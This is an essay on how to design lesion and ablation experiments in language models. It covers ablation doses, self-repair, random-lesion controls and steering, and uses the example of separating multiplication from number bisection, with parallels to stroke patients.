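Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce unnatural activations for almost any shape that the natural activations form. They also found unnatural activations with three common intervention methods. Such activations are harmless if the difference does not affect what later layers compute. But they can trigger a pathway the model does not normally use, and the model may then give the answer the researcher predicted for the wrong reason.

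Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far an ablation moves a value. They compare two versions of a problem with different answers and define a dose, which in slightly simplified notation is

dose = (v − m) / d

Here v is the neuron's value after the ablation, m is the midpoint of its normal values on the two versions, and d is half the difference between them. The undamaged neuron has a dose of +1. At a dose of 0 it no longer distinguishes the two versions, and at −1 it has its normal value for the other version.

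The neuron from the opening section has a value of 8 for "7 × 8 =" and 2 for "3 × 4 =". The midpoint is 5 and half the difference is 3, so zeroing the neuron gives a dose of (0 − 5)/3 ≈ −1.7. This does more than remove the information, because it pushes the neuron past 2, its value for the wrong problem. Mean ablation is usually milder, and here it gives a dose of 0. But in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, in which models judged whether statements were true, it reached a dose of magnitude 5.1. That can happen when a neuron has similar values on both versions, because even a small change is then large compared with the difference between them.

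*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) prefers mean ablation because zeroing inflates a component's apparent importance. For number codes, it would be safer to try several replacement values, report the dose of each, and trust a dissociation only if it appears with every value.

### When other parts compensate

In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that made up for the loss of others. Researchers soon found similar compensation, called self-repair, in larger models.

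*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this compensation by backup heads on the original task, in which the model reads that John gave a drink to someone and has to name Mary rather than John. The intact model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Ablating the three heads that normally supply the name reduced this lead only to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate ablations. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) also found that the remaining components recovered about half of the loss predicted from the removed ones.

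Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on after damage. They think some later neurons oppose a signal all the time, and that their opposition weakens when an ablation weakens the signal. A backup that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the signal falls below some level, then suddenly contribute more. Instead, the contributions changed almost linearly with the dose. Of the 81 later units they tested, 52 reliably opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found layers correcting one another in undamaged models, which fits this account. But Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied true-or-false judgments, and they accept that other components may become active only after damage.

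Either kind of compensation could create a false dissociation. Suppose one part of the model supplies information for both multiplication and bisection, but later layers can make up for its loss only in multiplication. Ablating that part would impair only bisection, so the part would look specific to magnitude.

A researcher can check whether later components compensate for an ablation by holding them at their pre-ablation values. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads fixed in this way, the lead fell by a further 0.57. If multiplication fails only when the later components are held fixed, the ablated part did contribute to multiplication.

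Redundancy can hide a part's role even without repair. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination for cases where several pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Removing one of them then changes little. In models trained to sort, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) found that ablating certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percent, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 percent.

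Redundancy may also increase with size. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms of aphasia after damaging single layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. When they damaged several layers at once, removing a quarter of the weights in one type of MLP matrix produced repetition loops in 41 percent of answers. A failed search for a multiplication lesion is therefore weak evidence that none exists until researchers have also tried removing components in groups. Gong and colleagues' method helps because it removes a known group and then looks for components whose ablation does more harm than it did before.

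### Why the test needs new problems

A component chosen for having the largest effect on one set of multiplication problems will usually have a smaller effect on new ones, because this choice tends to favour components whose effects happen to be larger on the first set.

Wu and colleagues measured how much selectivity dropped on new examples in neurons that seemed to respond to one concept. They defined selectivity as the distance, in standard deviations, between a neuron's responses to that concept and its responses to others. In a typical model, the distance was about 6 on the examples used to choose the neurons but only about 2 on new ones. Several neurons scored lower than neurons chosen for made-up concepts.

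*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) goes further by using three separate sets of prompts. It selects attention heads on one, calculates their replacement values on another, and measures the effect of the ablation on the third. A number experiment could use the same three-way split.

A fair test could also check the search for lesions. The researcher would mix the multiplication and bisection problems, split them at random into two groups, and look for a lesion specific to each group. The groups don't really differ, so any dissociation must come from the search. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) uses a similar control when choosing the best of 1,089 locations in a model. It shuffles the labels and records the best score that any location reaches by chance.

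### The same problems in patients

A patient tested long after a stroke may have relearned part of the times table. Self-repair in a model happens while it processes a single problem and involves no learning. A model trained further after the ablation would be a closer parallel to a recovered patient. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports that, in some sequence-labelling networks, the effect of removing a component differed about tenfold depending on whether the network was then retrained.

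Brains can also reorganize. Han and colleagues note that people who lose a hemisphere early in life can develop close to normal cognition. After a left-sided stroke in an adult, the undamaged right intraparietal sulcus may support magnitude processing, much as a redundant component can preserve an ability in a model.

A lesion can also disturb distant regions that are physically intact, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. Similarly, a later layer in a model can fail because its input has become abnormal. Researchers can detect this by restoring the layer's normal input or output, which they cannot do in a patient.

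### Four kinds of task

The test would need tasks that separate the main components of number ability:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a product | 7 × 8 |
| Multi-digit calculation | 47 × 8 |
| Exact comparison | Which is larger, 68 or 73? |
| Approximate judgment | What is midway between 42 and 70? |

A fair bisection test needs carefully chosen numbers. A model could find the midpoint of 38 and 74 by averaging the tens digits to get 5 and the units digits to get 6. That shortcut fails for 42 and 70, which have the same midpoint, because the tens digits average 5.5 and the units digits average 1.

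Bisection alone is not enough to test magnitude, because the model could still find the midpoint of 42 and 70 by adding them and halving the result. If a lesion impairs both bisection and multi-digit calculation, the model may have lost the ability to work out the midpoint exactly. Comparisons such as "three dozen" with "twenty-eight" would provide a second measure. Cacioli found that Llama's accuracy on these rose from 75 percent when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89 percent when it was three times as large, as we would expect from a model that judges approximate size.

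The model should have to answer immediately. If it can write out intermediate steps, it may work out a product it can no longer retrieve, as ATH could work out subtractions when she had enough time.

The undamaged model should also score about the same on every task, since damage tends to impair harder tasks first. Han and colleagues kept average accuracy between 81 and 85 percent across their four domains. Answers should have the same format across tasks. For example, 7 × 8 and the midpoint of 42 and 70 are both 56, so damage to the model's ability to write "56" would affect both tasks. Asking the model to repeat 56 would test that ability directly.

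Holding out new problems is harder for the times table, which has only 36 facts for the numbers from 2 to 9 if 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 count as one. If the model stores each fact separately, a lesion found with 7 × 8 may spare 6 × 9. The researcher should test the lesion on new wordings of the same facts and on facts left out of the search. An effect on the new wordings alone would suggest separate storage, while an effect on both would suggest a shared mechanism. The statistics should treat each fact as one unit, because ten wordings of 7 × 8 are not ten independent tests.

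### Two lesions and four scores

Here are invented results for a model that scores 95 percent on both tasks before any damage:

| | Products | Bisection |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95% | 95% |
| After lesion 1 | 40% | 90% |
| After lesion 2 | 88% | 55% |

Lesion 1 lowers the two scores by 55 and 5 points, and lesion 2 lowers them by 7 and 40. The interaction measures how much the difference between the tasks depends on the lesion:

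(55 − 5) − (7 − 40) = 50 + 33 = 83 points

If damage of any kind tended to lower scores on products 20 points more than scores on bisection, it would add 20 to both brackets and cancel out. The scores also cross, which rules out a single shared resource.

Researchers should report the result for each lesion as well as the interaction, because the interaction can be large even when only one lesion is selective. If lesion 1 had lowered the scores by 85 and 2 points and lesion 2 had lowered both by 10, the interaction would still be 83, but only lesion 1 would be selective. Wu and colleagues ablated neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 models. The interaction was reliably positive in all 17, but both lesions were selective in only five.

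### Choosing random lesions

The simplest control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling neurons linked to grammar changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2 percent of the time, compared with about 3.6 percent for random neurons. This control shows that the location of the damage matters, but it is a weaker test of selectivity because random lesions do so little harm to either task. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's scores on four benchmarks did not fall to zero until nearly 10 percent of its neurons had been removed at random.

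Random lesions can overturn a conclusion. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested attention heads that seemed to represent gene regulation in a model of cells. Removing 20 random heads did more harm than removing those heads.

Another control is to shift random neurons by as much as the targeted ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) did this in the same layers, measuring the shifts in standard deviations. Shifting random neurons did about 1 percent as much damage as shifting the targeted ones, so the size of the shift could not explain the targeted effect.

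A test of selectivity should compare the targeted lesions with random lesions that do as much overall harm. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the damage from their targeted set. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, acknowledge that they need such a control. One of their lesions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Almost any specific ability is likely to fail after that much damage.

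In the invented example, lesion 1 lowers the scores on the two tasks by a total of 60 points and lesion 2 lowers them by 47. The researcher would collect random lesions that lower the total by about as much and calculate how much more each one harms products than bisection. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. The interaction between two random lesions then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. The example's interaction of 83 points is almost six times that, so random damage would almost never produce it.

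If the standard deviation were 30 points, the interaction's would be about 42, and roughly one random pair in 40 would reach 83. This assumes a normal distribution and that the lesions were chosen in advance rather than picked as the most lopsided from a long search.

Each lesion's effect also has to be compared with that of the average random lesion. Suppose random lesions harm products 20 points more than bisection on average. If lesion 1 harms products 50 points more than bisection, its difference is 30 points above that average. If lesion 2 harms bisection 33 points more than products, its difference is 53 points from the average in the other direction. Lesion 2 would then be the more convincing of the two, although its raw difference is smaller.

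### Varying the dose

Instead of replacing a value completely, the researcher can move it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way. With more invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Strength of ablation | Lesion 1: products, bisection | Lesion 2: products, bisection | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85, 95 | 95, 88 | 17 |
| 50% | 70, 94 | 93, 78 | 39 |
| 75% | 54, 92 | 91, 66 | 63 |
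| 100% | 40, 90 | 88, 55 | 83 |

The steady rise is good evidence that each lesion affects one ability more than the other throughout the range. If the interaction stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped to 83, the final step might have pushed the activations outside their normal range. If performance on products fell before performance on bisection with either lesion, the likelier explanation would be general damage, to which products are more sensitive.

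The test should also include models from several families and more than one way of finding components, because a dissociation found in one model by one method could be peculiar to that model or method. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how active they were instead of by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, selectivity for English became more common and selectivity for Chinese became less common.

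### What steering adds

Steering can test for a graded change that general damage is unlikely to cause. Suppose a researcher adds a magnitude direction at increasing strength while the model estimates the midpoint of 42 and 70. If the model's estimate rises from 56 to 58 and then 61, and falls when the researcher subtracts the direction, while its answer to 7 × 8 remains 56, the direction predictably changes the estimate without affecting the product. An ablation shows only that the estimates got worse, and they may be too high in some cases and too low in others.

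Random directions of equal length are an essential control, because they shifted Yadav's comparisons about as much as the magnitude direction did. Wu and colleagues also require that steering towards a contrasting concept reverse the effect. They choose the layer and strength using one set of concepts and measure the effect on another. A researcher studying magnitude could choose these settings using one range of numbers and test them on another.

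An unchanged product does not by itself show that the direction is specific to magnitude. The model may give 56 such a high probability for 7 × 8 that a small push along the direction cannot change its written answer, while its estimate of a midpoint is easier to shift. The researcher should also measure how much the push changes the probability of 56 in each task. If that probability falls as much for 7 × 8 as for the midpoint, the direction is not specific to magnitude.

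Even a clean steering result would show only that the direction is sufficient to shift the estimate. The researcher would have to ablate the direction to test whether it is also necessary. Steering magnitude also cannot show whether the model can fail at products while still estimating magnitude, which is the other half of the double dissociation.
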